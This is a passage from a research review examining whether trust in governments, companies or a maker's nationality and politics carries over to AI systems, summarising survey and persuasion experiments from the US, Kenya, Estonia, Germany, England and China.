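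The paper describes an exception. Among people who saw little risk, those with high trust in government are said to have trusted the chatbot more than staff, while those with low trust preferred staff. The coefficients imply something different. The researchers coded chatbots as 0 and staff as 1, so the extra effect of trust in government when staff provide the service is

0.286 − 0.268 × perceived risk

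This comes to about 0.55 for someone whose perceived risk is one standard deviation below average and about 0.02 for someone one standard deviation above. At low perceived risk, lower trust in government should therefore make the chatbot more appealing relative to staff. Unless the paper misreports its coding or a sign, the exception runs in the opposite direction, closer to Castelo's idea than the researchers thought.

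The study has other weaknesses. The favorable news praised officials' integrity and mentioned better training for civil servants, which is a reason to trust human staff in particular. One of the two risk items was whether government services are "safe and reliable", which is hard to distinguish from trust in them. Participants were randomly assigned news to read, but the main analysis uses the trust they reported rather than the news they read, so its results are correlations. Little can go wrong when someone asks for office hours, so the study is a weak test of a theory about corrupt officials handing out resources.

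### Government chatbots in Estonia

Alishani and Homburg surveyed 1,058 people in Estonia in July and August 2024. Each participant read two stories about someone using a government "virtual assistant", one to find out how to renew a passport and the other to get medical help and book an appointment. The researchers randomly varied how much information the assistant asked for and whether it explained its answers. Neither made a detectable difference to whether people intended to use such a chatbot.

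Trust in government did not clearly predict willingness either. On seven-point scales, each extra point of trust went with 0.034 points more willingness in the passport story (95% interval about 0 to 0.07) and 0.037 in the medical one (about 0 to 0.08). Even at the top of these ranges, willingness would differ by less than half a point between people with the lowest and highest possible trust in government.

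This is weaker evidence against trust transfer than it looks, because the analysis also held constant how useful people thought the chatbot was and how far they trusted the technology. Trust in an institution should work through those beliefs. If a citizen thinks the chatbot is reliable because she trusts the government, most of the effect is counted under trust in technology rather than trust in government.

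The paper's variance inflation factors, which measure how far each predictor overlaps with the others, suggest that this could matter. The factor for trust in government is 1.26 to 1.28, so the other predictors account for about a fifth of the variation in that trust (1 − 1/1.26 is 0.21). Alishani and Homburg report no model that includes trust in government but leaves out usefulness and trust in technology, so the total association could be considerably larger than 0.04. They do show that trust in government adds little once the model accounts for people's views of the chatbot itself.

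Research on Estonia's internet voting has produced similarly conflicting findings. Alishani and Homburg cite a study in which trust in the voting technology was the only consistent predictor of use over time, while Chen and colleagues cite another in which trust in institutions was a key driver.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Even a strong correlation between trust in the government and trust in its chatbot would not show that the government's name makes people rely on it. In both studies, every participant considered a government service. Suppose that researchers measure the weight people give to an AI's advice and get these results, again invented:

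| | Government's AI | Company's AI, if trust does not transfer | Company's AI, if trust transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who trust the government | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| People who distrust the government | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

A researcher who asks only about the government's AI sees only the first column, which shows a strong correlation whether or not trust transfers. If trust does not transfer, something else produces the correlation, and replacing the government's name with the company's would change nothing. Belief in science and technology could plausibly be the cause, since it predicts views of AI well in the World Values Survey. Some people may also be more trusting in general. Causation can also run the other way, because a good experience with an online service may improve someone's opinion of the government that provides it.

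Randomly varying the name solves most of these problems, but the average effect can still be misleading. If half of the participants trust the government, the average weight in the table is 0.45 in every column. The name would have no average effect even if trust did transfer, because it attracts some people and repels others. Researchers therefore need to measure trust in the institution beforehand and check whether its name has more effect on those who trust it. Flanders and Nungsari propose roughly this kind of experiment, in which the AI's technical abilities stay the same while the deploying institution changes.

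### A randomised test in Kenya

Chen and colleagues ran an experiment with such a design in early 2024, although the service was not an AI system. They told 11,290 people, mostly in Nairobi, about My County Hub, a new online portal for paying parking fees, permits and local taxes. They randomly assigned each participant to read that the portal was being launched by their county government, by Safaricom (Kenya's largest telecoms company), or by both together. Participants trusted Safaricom more than their county government (3.52 against 3.15 on a four-point scale).

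| Compared with naming the county government alone | Both named | Safaricom alone named |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in county government | No detectable difference | Lower |
| Stated willingness to use the portal | No detectable difference | Higher |
| Asking for more information | 2 points higher, possibly chance | 5 points higher |

Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether trust in Safaricom would carry over to its partner, the government. It did not. They suggest that people already had firm views about their government and had no way to punish Safaricom for vouching for it. The first obstacle should be smaller for a new chatbot, since most people have no firm views about it.

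The results on the portal itself matter more for deployers. People were more willing to use the same service when they read that Safaricom alone ran it. As trust transfer predicts, the increase came mainly from those who already trusted Safaricom, whatever they thought of the county government. The evidence is not conclusive, because only 761 participants distrusted Safaricom and an effect among them would have been hard to detect. People who trust Safaricom may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as how much they already use its services.

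Participants who already distrusted their county government trusted it even less after reading that Safaricom would run the portal. Chen and colleagues interpret this as substitution, in which people come to see the company as doing the state's job. They warn officials against advertising a private partner just to increase sign-ups.

The experiment may understate how much the deployer's name matters. All three descriptions said that people could reach the portal through M-Pesa, Safaricom's payment service, so even the group that read only about the county government had a hint of the company's involvement. The Kenyan state also owns 35% of Safaricom. On the other hand, over 90% of the participants were under 35, 70% were men, and they were unusually trusting compared with respondents to other Kenyan surveys.

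Asking for more information is a real, if small, action, but the portal takes payments and gives no advice. The experiment is therefore evidence that an organisation's name can affect whether people want to open a digital service. It doesn't test whether they would believe an AI they found there, and a reputation for running a reliable phone network might do little to persuade them.

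## Does acceptance change with the kind of organisation behind the system?

In the Kenyan experiment, people were more willing to use a payment portal when they read that a company ran it instead of their county government. Other researchers have similarly varied the organisation behind an AI system, usually one that a government would use, and asked people whether they approve. The organisation affects the answers, but often only modestly. In the clearest test, naming a different agency changed how much people trusted it to use AI responsibly but barely changed their support for the plan. Who built the software seems to matter less than how the agency treats the people it makes decisions about.

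### A local sheriff or the FBI

In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues asked 4,198 Americans to imagine that a law enforcement agency was considering an AI tool. The researchers randomly varied three details. The agency was either the participant's local sheriff's office or the FBI. The tool either predicted where crime was likely or reviewed cases for signs of police misconduct. In half of the versions, the agency admitted that it lacked the resources and in-house expertise to use the tool fully. Every version included critics' warnings that such systems may make errors and violate privacy.

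Participants then answered four questions on five-point scales. The table gives the average difference when the description named the sheriff instead of the FBI, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Question | Effect of naming the sheriff | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agency to use the tool responsibly | +0.27 | 0.19 to 0.34 |
| Support for the plan | +0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
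| Willingness to pay more tax for it | +0.14 | 0.06 to 0.22 |
| Willingness to share personal data | +0.12 | 0.04 to 0.21 |

The agency's name affected trust nearly four times as much as it affected support. Average support was slightly below the midpoint of the scale for both the sheriff (2.84) and the FBI (2.76), so naming the sheriff, the more trusted agency, did not win people over to a use of AI they doubted. But it did make them less opposed to contributing. About 42% of those who read about the FBI were strongly against providing tax money and personal data, compared with 35% of those who read about the sheriff. These were survey answers, and nobody paid tax or handed over data.

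Schiff and colleagues attribute the difference to proximity. Local officers know their community and deal with it often, so residents may expect them to make better decisions for it. Party politics could also explain much of the difference. Naming the sheriff raised trust by about 0.6 points among Republicans but lowered it by 0.09 among strong Democrats. Most American sheriffs identify as Republicans, and a Democrat was president when the survey ran, from November 2021 to January 2022. The overall effect of 0.27 is an average across these groups and might well differ under another president.

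Another possible explanation is that predicting where to send officers sounds more like a sheriff's job than the FBI's. If so, the sheriff's advantage should have been smaller when the tool checked for misconduct, but the researchers found no sign of that.

Party also affects whether people want AI to replace an official. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *Ad Machina*, asked about 2,500 Americans whether AI should set the Federal Reserve's base interest rate. President Trump had appointed Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair at the time, and President Biden had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully mention either president. Support for AI was higher when participants read that a president from the other party had appointed Powell. Among people who changed their view of which party Powell was aligned with, the estimated increase was over 45%.

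The sheriff may have gained more trust than support partly because changing the agency in a vignette also changes the human officers whose work the AI would assist or replace. Someone who trusts her sheriff has more reason to trust the sheriff's AI, but less reason to want the office to change how it works. These two effects would partly cancel out when people are asked whether they support the plan.

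The other details in the policing experiment had no detectable effect overall. People were about as favourable to AI that predicts crime as to AI that checks on officers. More surprisingly, they were also about as favourable when the agency admitted that it lacked expertise. If trust in an agency carries over to its AI because people think the agency is competent, the admission should have weakened that trust. Perhaps the warning about errors had already lowered everyone's expectations, or people gave the agency credit for its honesty. Schiff and colleagues did not vary the tool's accuracy, its transparency or the degree of human control, so the sheriff's advantage can't be compared with the effects of those features.

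### In-house software and procedural safeguards

In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Haim and Yogev (2025) report a conjoint experiment in which 1,213 American adults each judged five proposals to use an algorithm in a government programme. The proposals varied at random on nine attributes, and participants judged how acceptable, fair and efficient each one was. The researchers predicted that acceptance would be higher if the government had developed the algorithm in-house, and that it would also rise with accuracy, transparency, explanations, oversight and human involvement.

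They credit four features with raising acceptance: an explanation of the decision, notice that an algorithm is in use, the option of a hearing, and human involvement. They do not include in-house development, which suggests that its effect was comparatively small, though there may still have been one. Accuracy had the largest effect on how efficient people thought the algorithm was, while the policy area had the largest effect on how acceptable and fair they thought it was.

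The government deploys the algorithm in every proposal, so in-house development only changes who builds it. The four features that raised acceptance mostly depend on the deployer. For example, the agency can grant a hearing to someone who has lost a benefit, but a software company cannot. The results are therefore compatible with people caring a good deal about the deployer, if that includes how it behaves as well as what kind of organisation it is. A person who loses a benefit may reasonably care more about being able to appeal than about whether civil servants or contractors wrote the code.

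### The designer of a sentencing algorithm

Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2019), in *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, also used a conjoint experiment, as part of a series on forecasts of political events and reoffending. They concluded that the public cares little about several factors that commonly worry scholars, though the developer's reputation does not seem to be one of them. Wenzelburger, König and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms in the public sector*, cite the 2022 version of Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward's paper as evidence that the developer's reputation affects acceptance and that people trust a system less when it is completely automated.

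In *Big Data and Trust in Public Policy Automation*, Waggoner, Kennedy and colleagues (2019) compared the effect of the developer with that of other features. They showed 661 online participants pairs of algorithms that a judge might use in sentencing and asked which they preferred. The algorithms differed in who designed them, what role humans played, how transparent the code was, where the data came from, how many past defendants the data covered (1,000 to 1,000,000) and how many facts about each defendant they used (up to 137).

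The two measures of quantity had the largest effects, ahead of the designer, transparency and the human role, though the human role also had a substantial effect. The descriptions did not mention accuracy, so people may have inferred it from a large amount of data, which is not a reliable sign. The figure of 137 comes from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. Waggoner and colleagues cite research by Dressel and Farid in which an algorithm that used only two facts about each defendant performed just as well.

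The researchers also tested which features people would look up. They gave 231 participants 15 seconds to click on boxes that each revealed one feature of an algorithm, then asked whether they would support its use in their state. Of the six boxes, participants kept the one on the amount of data open longest, followed by those on transparency, the human role and the number of facts. The designer's identity was not in the top four. This is weak evidence, because the differences were small and many people seem to have clicked more or less at random, but it is a useful check on conjoint experiments, which show everyone the designer's identity.

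### Trust in the organisation compared with accuracy

Wenzelburger and colleagues argue that people judge a public-sector algorithm mainly by its context, including who runs it. Citizens rarely operate such an algorithm themselves, so they can't judge it from experience, but they usually have an opinion of the police or of hospitals.

Researchers surveyed 2,661 Germans about algorithms that predict either burglaries or skin cancer. Half of the participants first saw example algorithms that caught 5% to 15% of cases, and the other half saw examples that caught 85% to 95%. Seeing the higher rates raised average acceptance by only 0.03 for policing and 0.02 for skin cancer on a scale from 0 to 1, and both increases could be due to chance. But trust in the institutions involved, such as the police and courts or doctors and hospitals, was strongly associated with acceptance.

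The results are not a fair test of whether people care more about who runs an algorithm than about whether it works. Participants rated the use of such algorithms in general, not the particular examples they had seen. Someone shown a poor example could still support the general idea, since the police could buy a better one. Many participants also spent too little time on the introduction to have taken in its explanation of the accuracy figures properly.

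The researchers randomised accuracy but not trust, and they acknowledge that the link with trust may have other causes. Participants' views of the algorithm could also have affected their trust in the institution, because they answered the trust questions after seeing the examples. Collins and Jones (2023), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, tested whether using AI changes trust in an institution, through a survey experiment covering government, companies, police and hospitals. Using AI generally lowered trust, but trust in government agencies rose slightly.

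### How a company behaves

A company's reputation partly reflects how it has behaved, and researchers can vary the behaviour they describe without naming a real firm. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, had 600 people in Singapore rate short descriptions of companies that develop AI. Each participant rated 40 companies, and the researchers excluded the first 13 from the analysis as practice. The table shows the main effects on the ratings.

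| What the company does | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully explains how its AI works | Explains nothing | +1.82 |
| Considers the benefits to society and acts on customers' feedback | Does neither | +1.52 |
| Follows international standards | Follows its own standards | +0.62 |
| Trains its AI on a large amount of public data | Uses a small amount | +0.43 |
| Makes AI that also handles many complex environments | Makes AI for standard environments only | +0.14 |

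Openness and concern for society had more than ten times the effect of performance, but much of this gap could come from the wording. Even the least capable AI in the experiment could do its job in standard environments, so nobody rated a company whose product often failed. But a company that "provides no explanations" sounds as if it has something to hide. Prissé and colleagues suggest that participants assumed the technology would be good enough for their ordinary needs.

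The descriptions did not suggest that an ordinary person would understand the company's explanations. People may therefore have valued the company's willingness to explain itself more than anything they expected to learn. This fits the idea of trust transfer, with the company's integrity and benevolence mattering more than its competence.

Real reputations are harder to study, because a famous company's name brings to mind its size, nationality and products as well as its conduct. Hengstler, Enkel and Duelli concluded from nine case studies that firms promote trust in AI by linking it to the developer's reputation. Prissé and colleagues, who cite this work, point out that it does not show how reputation increases or decreases trust.

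### Clinicians who can check the tool

Most people who answer these surveys could not test a sentencing or cancer algorithm. Clinicians can at least read the trials and compare a tool's output with what happens to their patients. If people rely on an organisation's name mainly because they lack other information, the name should matter less to clinicians.

*AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* (Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou, 2024) reports interviews with 13 obstetricians and midwives in England, whose answers fit this explanation well. They discussed software that would use a baby's heart rate and other information to estimate risk during labour. When asked whether it would matter who had developed the tool, they were broadly indifferent between public bodies and private companies. One obstetrician said that it wouldn't matter much "as long as it worked". They asked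 instead how often the software would detect a baby short of oxygen and which women it had been tested on, and they wanted to judge the evidence for themselves.

Several clinicians in the study by Dlugatch and colleagues thought their patients might feel differently, because people distrust companies that profit from health care. One said the tool would be easier to "sell to patients" if a British university had developed it. Dlugatch and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which the general public favoured AI from the public sector.

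A simple model shows why evidence should make the name less important. Suppose a clinician begins with an expectation based on the developer's name, which she takes as seriously as results from k test cases. She then sees how the tool performs on n real cases:

expected accuracy = (k × accuracy suggested by the name + n × observed accuracy) ÷ (k + n)

Suppose that, based on the name alone, people expect 90% accuracy from a university's tool and 80% from a company's, with k equal to 20. If each tool then gets 85% of 180 cases right, a clinician who sees the results will expect 85.5% from the university's tool and 84.5% from the company's, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to one. A patient who never sees the results will still expect 90% and 80%.

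Interviews with radiologists cast doubt on this explanation. Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 radiologists at hospitals in Amsterdam and Zurich for *From resistance to reliance*. All had experience with AI in clinical work or research, and seven had helped to train, test or develop it. They were better able to check a tool than the obstetricians and midwives, who were discussing software still in development. Yet 16 of the 18 said that the institution behind an AI system affected their trust. Most preferred large universities, university hospitals and other non-commercial bodies to private companies.

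About as many radiologists mentioned the institution as mentioned accuracy and reliability (17), and more mentioned it than human oversight (15) or transparency (9). But these counts don't measure how much weight they gave each subject, and most of the radiologists ranked accuracy and reliability among the most important criteria. Two said that a good reputation might persuade them to try a system, but that they would adopt it only if it proved accurate.

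Those two suggest one way to reconcile the interviews. A department may be able to check a tool without having time to check every tool on the market. All 18 radiologists cared about saving time, and a careful evaluation takes a lot of it. A busy department might sensibly use the developer's name to decide which products to test, and then rely on the test results.

Radiologists may also use the developer's name to judge things that an accuracy test does not measure. One wanted development to be "free of commercial bias", and six wanted hospitals to keep ownership of the data they provide for training. A company's software could identify tumours perfectly while the company used the scans in ways the hospital would not accept. In the model above, more test cases reduce uncertainty about accuracy but not doubts about the developer's intentions.

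The English clinicians' answers may also understate how much the developer's name would matter to them in practice. Their condition was "as long as it worked", but a developer's name is most useful before clinicians know whether a system works. Some of them did say that they trusted universities such as Oxford, partly because of its reputation and its earlier software for monitoring babies' heart rates. Others expected companies to build better technology because they had more money. The radiologists worked at university hospitals and may simply have preferred developers like their own employers. With 31 people across the two studies, any of these explanations could be right.

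The radiologists' trust also rose when reputable hospitals had adopted a system. This cue concerns other deployers rather than the developer. A radiologist may assume that a well-known hospital tested the product before using it. But if that hospital had relied on the developer's name, its decision would add little new information.

### Developers, deployers and control

The interviews and most of the experiments concern the developer of an AI system. The main exception is the policing experiment, in which both agencies are public. None of these experiments keeps the description of the AI the same and varies only whether a public agency or a company deploys it. That comparison would be the most helpful one for a patient choosing between a hospital's chatbot and a technology company's.

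Naming only the developer leaves people to guess who controls the system. Someone who reads that a company developed a hospital's chatbot may assume that the company can read her messages and change the software at will. Suppose approval is 60% when a university developed the chatbot and 50% when a company did. If the description adds that the hospital keeps all the data and must approve every change, approval might be 61% and 59%. In this invented example, most of the apparent dislike of companies is worry about control. A conjoint experiment could separate dislike of companies from worry about control by adding a row for who controls the data.

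These studies also measure approval rather than reliance. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 1,019 people who had worked in law enforcement or the law. Many said they were sceptical of algorithms. But when predicting whether someone would reoffend, they gave an algorithm's advice more weight than advice from their peers or from an experienced judge. In decisions about warrants, they relied more on facial recognition than on eyewitnesses or anonymous informants.

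The professionals did not always favour the algorithm. On sentence length, they followed its advice about as much as a judge's, and less than that of prosecutors or an experienced probation officer. The experiments compared algorithms with human advisors and did not test different deployers. But if professionals can voice doubts about an algorithm and still use its advice, a deployer's name could plausibly change what people say about an AI system without changing how closely they follow it.

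## Does a foreign or politically opposed maker weaken an AI's influence?

Two experiments published in 2026 tested whether an AI can still persuade people who might object to its maker. Americans debated a chatbot, and researchers measured how far their opinions moved. In one experiment, introducing the chatbot as Chinese instead of American did not detectably change its influence. In the other, telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their political party reduced its influence by about a quarter. Both experiments concerned the AI's developer, and participants read nothing about a separate deployer.

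### The same chatbot as American or Chinese

*The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) analysed debates between an AI model and 403 American adults. Each participant first rated, from 0 to 100, either the statement that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or the statement that social media makes people stupid. They then read about a new AI model, described as either "DiscoveryAI" from an American company or "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one. Both were actually OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model then argued against the participant's view over three rounds of conversation.

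Participants' average agreement with the chatbot rose from 25.4 to 35.8 on a scale where 100 means full agreement. If 100 is treated as the chatbot's advice, they moved about 14% of the way toward it. People typically move 30% to 35% of the way in experiments with numerical advice, but here the chatbot always took the side opposite the participant's. The shift did not differ detectably between the two labels.

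The label did affect how much people said they trusted the model before they talked to it. Liu and colleagues found that human-like trust, the belief that the model is honest and cares about its users, was 0.26 standard deviations lower for the Chinese label. Functionality trust, the belief that the model is competent, was the same for both labels.

The transcripts contain little sign of hidden resistance. Another language model rated the opinion in each of the participants' 1,209 messages. Participants' opinions moved toward the chatbot's side at about the same rate under both labels, and they conceded points about as often. Only 10 messages disparaged the AI or its origin, and 4 of those were about the supposedly American model.

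### How strong is the evidence for no effect?

A study can fail to find a difference because none exists or because the study is too small to detect it. Liu and colleagues used two methods to distinguish between these explanations.

Liu and colleagues ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference of a chosen size or larger in either direction. They chose 0.28 standard deviations, the smallest effect the study was designed to detect, and could rule out a difference that large (p = 0.037). Judging from the published averages, that is about 5 points on the 100-point scale, or nearly half of the average shift, so the test is good evidence that the Chinese label did not halve the chatbot's influence. But a cut of 28%, like the one in the ChatGPT experiment, would be only about 3 points, and a study of this size would detect it at most half the time.

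The other method, a Bayes factor, compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here it was 12, which means that the data were 12 times as likely if the label had no effect as they were if it had some effect. Liu and colleagues used an approximation that, for a comparison like this one, works out at roughly

Bayes factor ≈ √n × e^(−t²/2)

where n is the number of participants and t is the observed difference divided by its standard error. With 403 participants, the factor can't go above √403, or about 20, even if the two groups are identical. The observed t was about 1, which reduces the factor to about 12.

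This result is less decisive than it sounds, because it depends on what "some effect" means. The approximation treats large effects as quite plausible, so a small observed difference counts in favour of no effect. A comparison between no effect and a reduction of about a quarter could have been much closer. The evidence for no effect is also weaker for the political topic, where the researchers most expected the label to matter. The Bayes factor there was 3.5, compared with 14 for the statement about social media.

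The transcripts provide a stricter test. The two groups' expressed opinions shifted by almost exactly the same amount between the first and last rounds, and the data ruled out a difference of 0.20 standard deviations or more. However, these shifts correlated only modestly with the changes participants reported.

A smaller problem is that Liu and colleagues excluded 40 people who could not recall the model's name or country. Judging by the message counts, 181 people remained in the American group and 222 in the Chinese one. More people may have forgotten the American label, in which case the exclusions could have made the groups slightly less comparable.

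### A warning about ChatGPT's politics

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Participants knew they were talking to ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to persuade them of the view most academic economists hold, without making up evidence.

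Before the conversation, participants read one of three messages or nothing. The table shows how much their agreement with the misconception then fell, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| What participants read first | Average fall in agreement | Loss of persuasion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | |
| AI can have biases, in no particular direction | About the same | None detected |
| ChatGPT's training data lean against your party | 0.93 | 23% (9% to 35%) |
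| A firmer version, with details about OpenAI's chief executive | 0.86 | 28% (16% to 40%) |

The stronger warning, which told people that ChatGPT was biased against them, also made complete changes of mind less common. Among people who read no warning, 34.4% gave up the misconception entirely, while 22.1% of those who read the stronger warning still did.

People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, but were not detectably more dismissive. They seem to have resisted ChatGPT's arguments by engaging with them rather than ignoring them. They also rated ChatGPT as less persuasive and were less willing to use it again to challenge their opinions.

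### Ownership or stated bias?

The stronger warning included facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with a politician from the other party. Republicans read that he had donated $200,000 to help re-elect President Biden and had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. The weaker warning mentioned only the training data, yet it had about four-fifths of the stronger warning's effect. The difference between the two effects was 0.07 points on the five-point scale, which could easily be due to chance.

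The claim that ChatGPT was biased therefore seems to account for most of the warnings' effect. The experiment can't show exactly how much the facts about Altman added, because the stronger warning also stated that skewed training data "causes" biased answers, where the weaker one used "may cause". No group read only about Altman, so those facts might have had a substantial effect on people who had not already read about the training data.

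Every participant, including those who read no message, knew that the chatbot was ChatGPT. DiGiuseppe and Robison varied what people believed about its politics, not who made it, and they could truthfully present the same company as leaning toward either party. Their result is evidence that a maker's perceived bias matters, but much weaker evidence that people react to the maker's name when nobody has told them about a bias.

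The message about bias in no particular direction supports this reading. If any reminder that AI is fallible made people more cautious, that message should have reduced persuasion too. But it was mild and mentioned that developers try to reduce bias, so it may have reassured people as much as it worried them.

### Why the two results differ

The results may differ less than they seem to. DiGiuseppe and Robison had more than 500 people per group, compared with about 200 in the experiment on Chinese and American labels, where a one-quarter reduction in the AI's influence could easily have gone undetected. But if the difference is real, the most likely explanation is that a nationality label leaves people to infer much more.

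People told that ZhengheAI is Chinese have to decide whether it is biased, and in which direction. There is no obvious Chinese position on whether social media makes people stupid. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants, by contrast, read that ChatGPT might lean against their side on economic issues, and then discussed economics with it. The warnings also told them to be aware of this as they talked, which is close to telling them to be on guard. Liu and colleagues suggest that a Chinese label might matter more in a debate about trade or Taiwan, where China would gain from persuading people.

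They also suggest that Americans may react less strongly to a foreign rival than to the opposing party at home. This is plausible, but if partisan hostility explained the ChatGPT result, the warnings should have had more effect on people who strongly disliked the other party. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no clear evidence that the effect was larger among these people or among strong partisans, though their experiment may have been too small to detect moderate differences between such groups.

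The invented brand is a less convincing explanation. Participants knew only what they had just read about ZhengheAI, so its nationality should have mattered more than a familiar product's would. But many had probably used ChatGPT, and the supposedly Chinese chatbot wrote just like it. A model actually developed in China might have argued differently and reminded people of its origin.

An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the chatbot and topic the same while telling one group only the country of origin, giving another only a warning about bias, giving a third both, and giving a fourth neither. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, it would need about 390 people per group, roughly twice as many as Liu and colleagues had.

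An AI's influence may also depend on when people learn about its bias. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants often moved toward the chatbot's side even when it opposed their party. When they divided a city's budget, for example, Democrats who had talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5.

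About 54% of the people who talked to a biased chatbot noticed the bias, and the chatbot seems to have influenced them about as much as it did the rest. A warning before a conversation may reduce a chatbot's influence more than a suspicion that develops during one. But the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice the bias, and because only about 50 people in each party noticed it, they might have missed a real difference.

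### Fact-checking by left- and right-leaning chatbots

A chatbot's political leaning made less difference when people used it to check the news. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots on the same OpenAI model. One searched left-leaning outlets such as The Guardian and Mother Jones, the other searched right-leaning outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart, and each had instructions to reflect the views of its side. Participants saw examples of the outlets but no party label.

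In the main experiment, 412 Americans rated how much they trusted eight political headlines on a five-point scale. They then checked four headlines with each chatbot and rated them again. Trust rose by 0.93 points on average when a chatbot confirmed a true headline and fell by 0.78 when it rejected a false one. People also tended to follow the chatbots' mistakes. Trust in true headlines fell by 0.96 when a chatbot called them false.

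These changes were similar whether or not the chatbot shared the participant's politics. Trust in true headlines rose slightly more when it did, but He and colleagues describe the difference as negligible. The exception was true headlines that favoured the other side. In the researchers' model, each extra step of perceived political distance between participant and chatbot changed the gain in trust by

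0.099 − 0.051 × distance between participant and headline

with all distances on a seven-point political scale. For a headline two steps from the participant's own politics, the chatbot's leaning makes almost no difference. For one four steps away, each step of distance from the chatbot reduces the gain by about 0.1 points.

People may discount a source mainly when its bias could explain its answer. A conservative has more reason to doubt a left-leaning chatbot when it confirms good news for Democrats than when it confirms good news for Republicans. This would also help explain why a Chinese label made no detectable difference in a debate about social media. But the same conservative should also doubt a left-leaning chatbot that rejects a headline favouring Republicans, and He and colleagues found no such pattern for false headlines.

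Participants also judged the chatbots' politics after using them, so some may have seen a chatbot as further from their own politics because it had confirmed unwelcome news. Both chatbots had to consult independent fact-checkers where possible, which may have made them seem less partisan than the list of outlets suggested.

### DeepSeek and ChatGPT in China

Research in China has compared a domestic AI model with a foreign one, but mostly by asking people their opinions of each. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in early 2025 who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. Respondents rated DeepSeek and ChatGPT on affective trust, a sense of emotional connection and support, and on cognitive trust, the belief that the model is competent and reliable. They also rated their institutional trust, meaning trust in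 the government and its AI policies. The table compares people whose institutional trust was one standard deviation below the average with those one standard deviation above it.

| Type of trust (1 to 5) | Institutional trust | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affective | Low | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| Affective | High | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |
| Cognitive | Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
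| Cognitive | High | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |

People who trusted Chinese institutions more felt much warmer toward DeepSeek, as trust transfer would predict. They also rated ChatGPT slightly higher than other people did, so DeepSeek's larger advantage among them did not come from rejecting the foreign model.

The same people rated both models, so a general tendency to trust everything can't easily explain why the gap widened. This makes the survey more informative than one about only a domestic system. But trust in government wasn't randomly assigned, and the survey didn't vary the origin of a single model. People with more institutional trust may have used DeepSeek more, or been less willing to get around the restrictions on ChatGPT in China. One of the affective trust questions, about whether people would be upset if the service were suspended, partly measures how much they depend on it. In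 the published questionnaire, all the questions about DeepSeek also come before those about ChatGPT, which could have affected the answers.

DeepSeek and ChatGPT also differ in much more than nationality, including their abilities, style and where they keep users' data. In interviews with Chinese users, Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* likewise found reasons for choosing an AI beyond a preference for Chinese systems. The survey shows that trust in institutions and a preference for the domestic model went together among these users, most of them young, but it can't show that one caused the other.

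Experiments that vary only the AI's stated origin come closer to showing cause. In *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, Cheng (2026) attributed the same model to participants' own country, a rival power or an international open-source community, and reports that the stated origin affected how people judged it. *The Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) describes four studies in which consumers were more likely to adopt content from a domestic AI, but only when the content was about their own country. They believed that a domestic AI would handle such topics better. People can therefore prefer a domestic AI because they think, perhaps mistakenly, that it is more competent, without being hostile to foreigners.

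### Stated trust and other kinds of reliance

The Chinese survey does not show that people who trust DeepSeek more are more likely to believe what it tells them. In the experiment with American and Chinese labels, people's trust in the chatbot did not predict how much it persuaded them in three of the four combinations of label and topic. In the fourth, where a chatbot labelled Chinese discussed surveillance, people with more human-like trust in it were persuaded less. That finding is exploratory and comes from only about a quarter of the sample, but it is another reason not to treat a trust score as a measure of influence.

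A change in stated trust can also understate a change in influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison's stronger warning reduced general trust in AI chatbots by only 0.10 standard deviations, but left agreement with the misconception 0.22 standard deviations higher than it would otherwise have been. The two studies' trust measures are not directly comparable, since Liu and colleagues asked about one model before the conversation, while DiGiuseppe and Robison asked about chatbots in general afterwards.

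The maker may matter less in a debate than in other forms of reliance, because a debating chatbot gives reasons that people can judge for themselves. A patient who reads only that her symptoms are not urgent has no reasons to judge, so she may depend more on what she thinks of the organisation behind the advice. Participants in both debate experiments were not told in advance that the chatbot would try to change their minds, and their opinions were measured straight after a short conversation. Over weeks of use, people might forget where a chatbot came from, or become more suspicious of it.

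The debates also didn't test whether people would choose to use a chatbot at all, because the researchers assigned one to every participant. When He and colleagues let another 293 people choose their fact-checker, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Politics affected which chatbot people chose, even though a chatbot's leaning had little effect on whether people believed it in the main experiment.

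## Do people discount AI advice when the deployer stands to gain from it?

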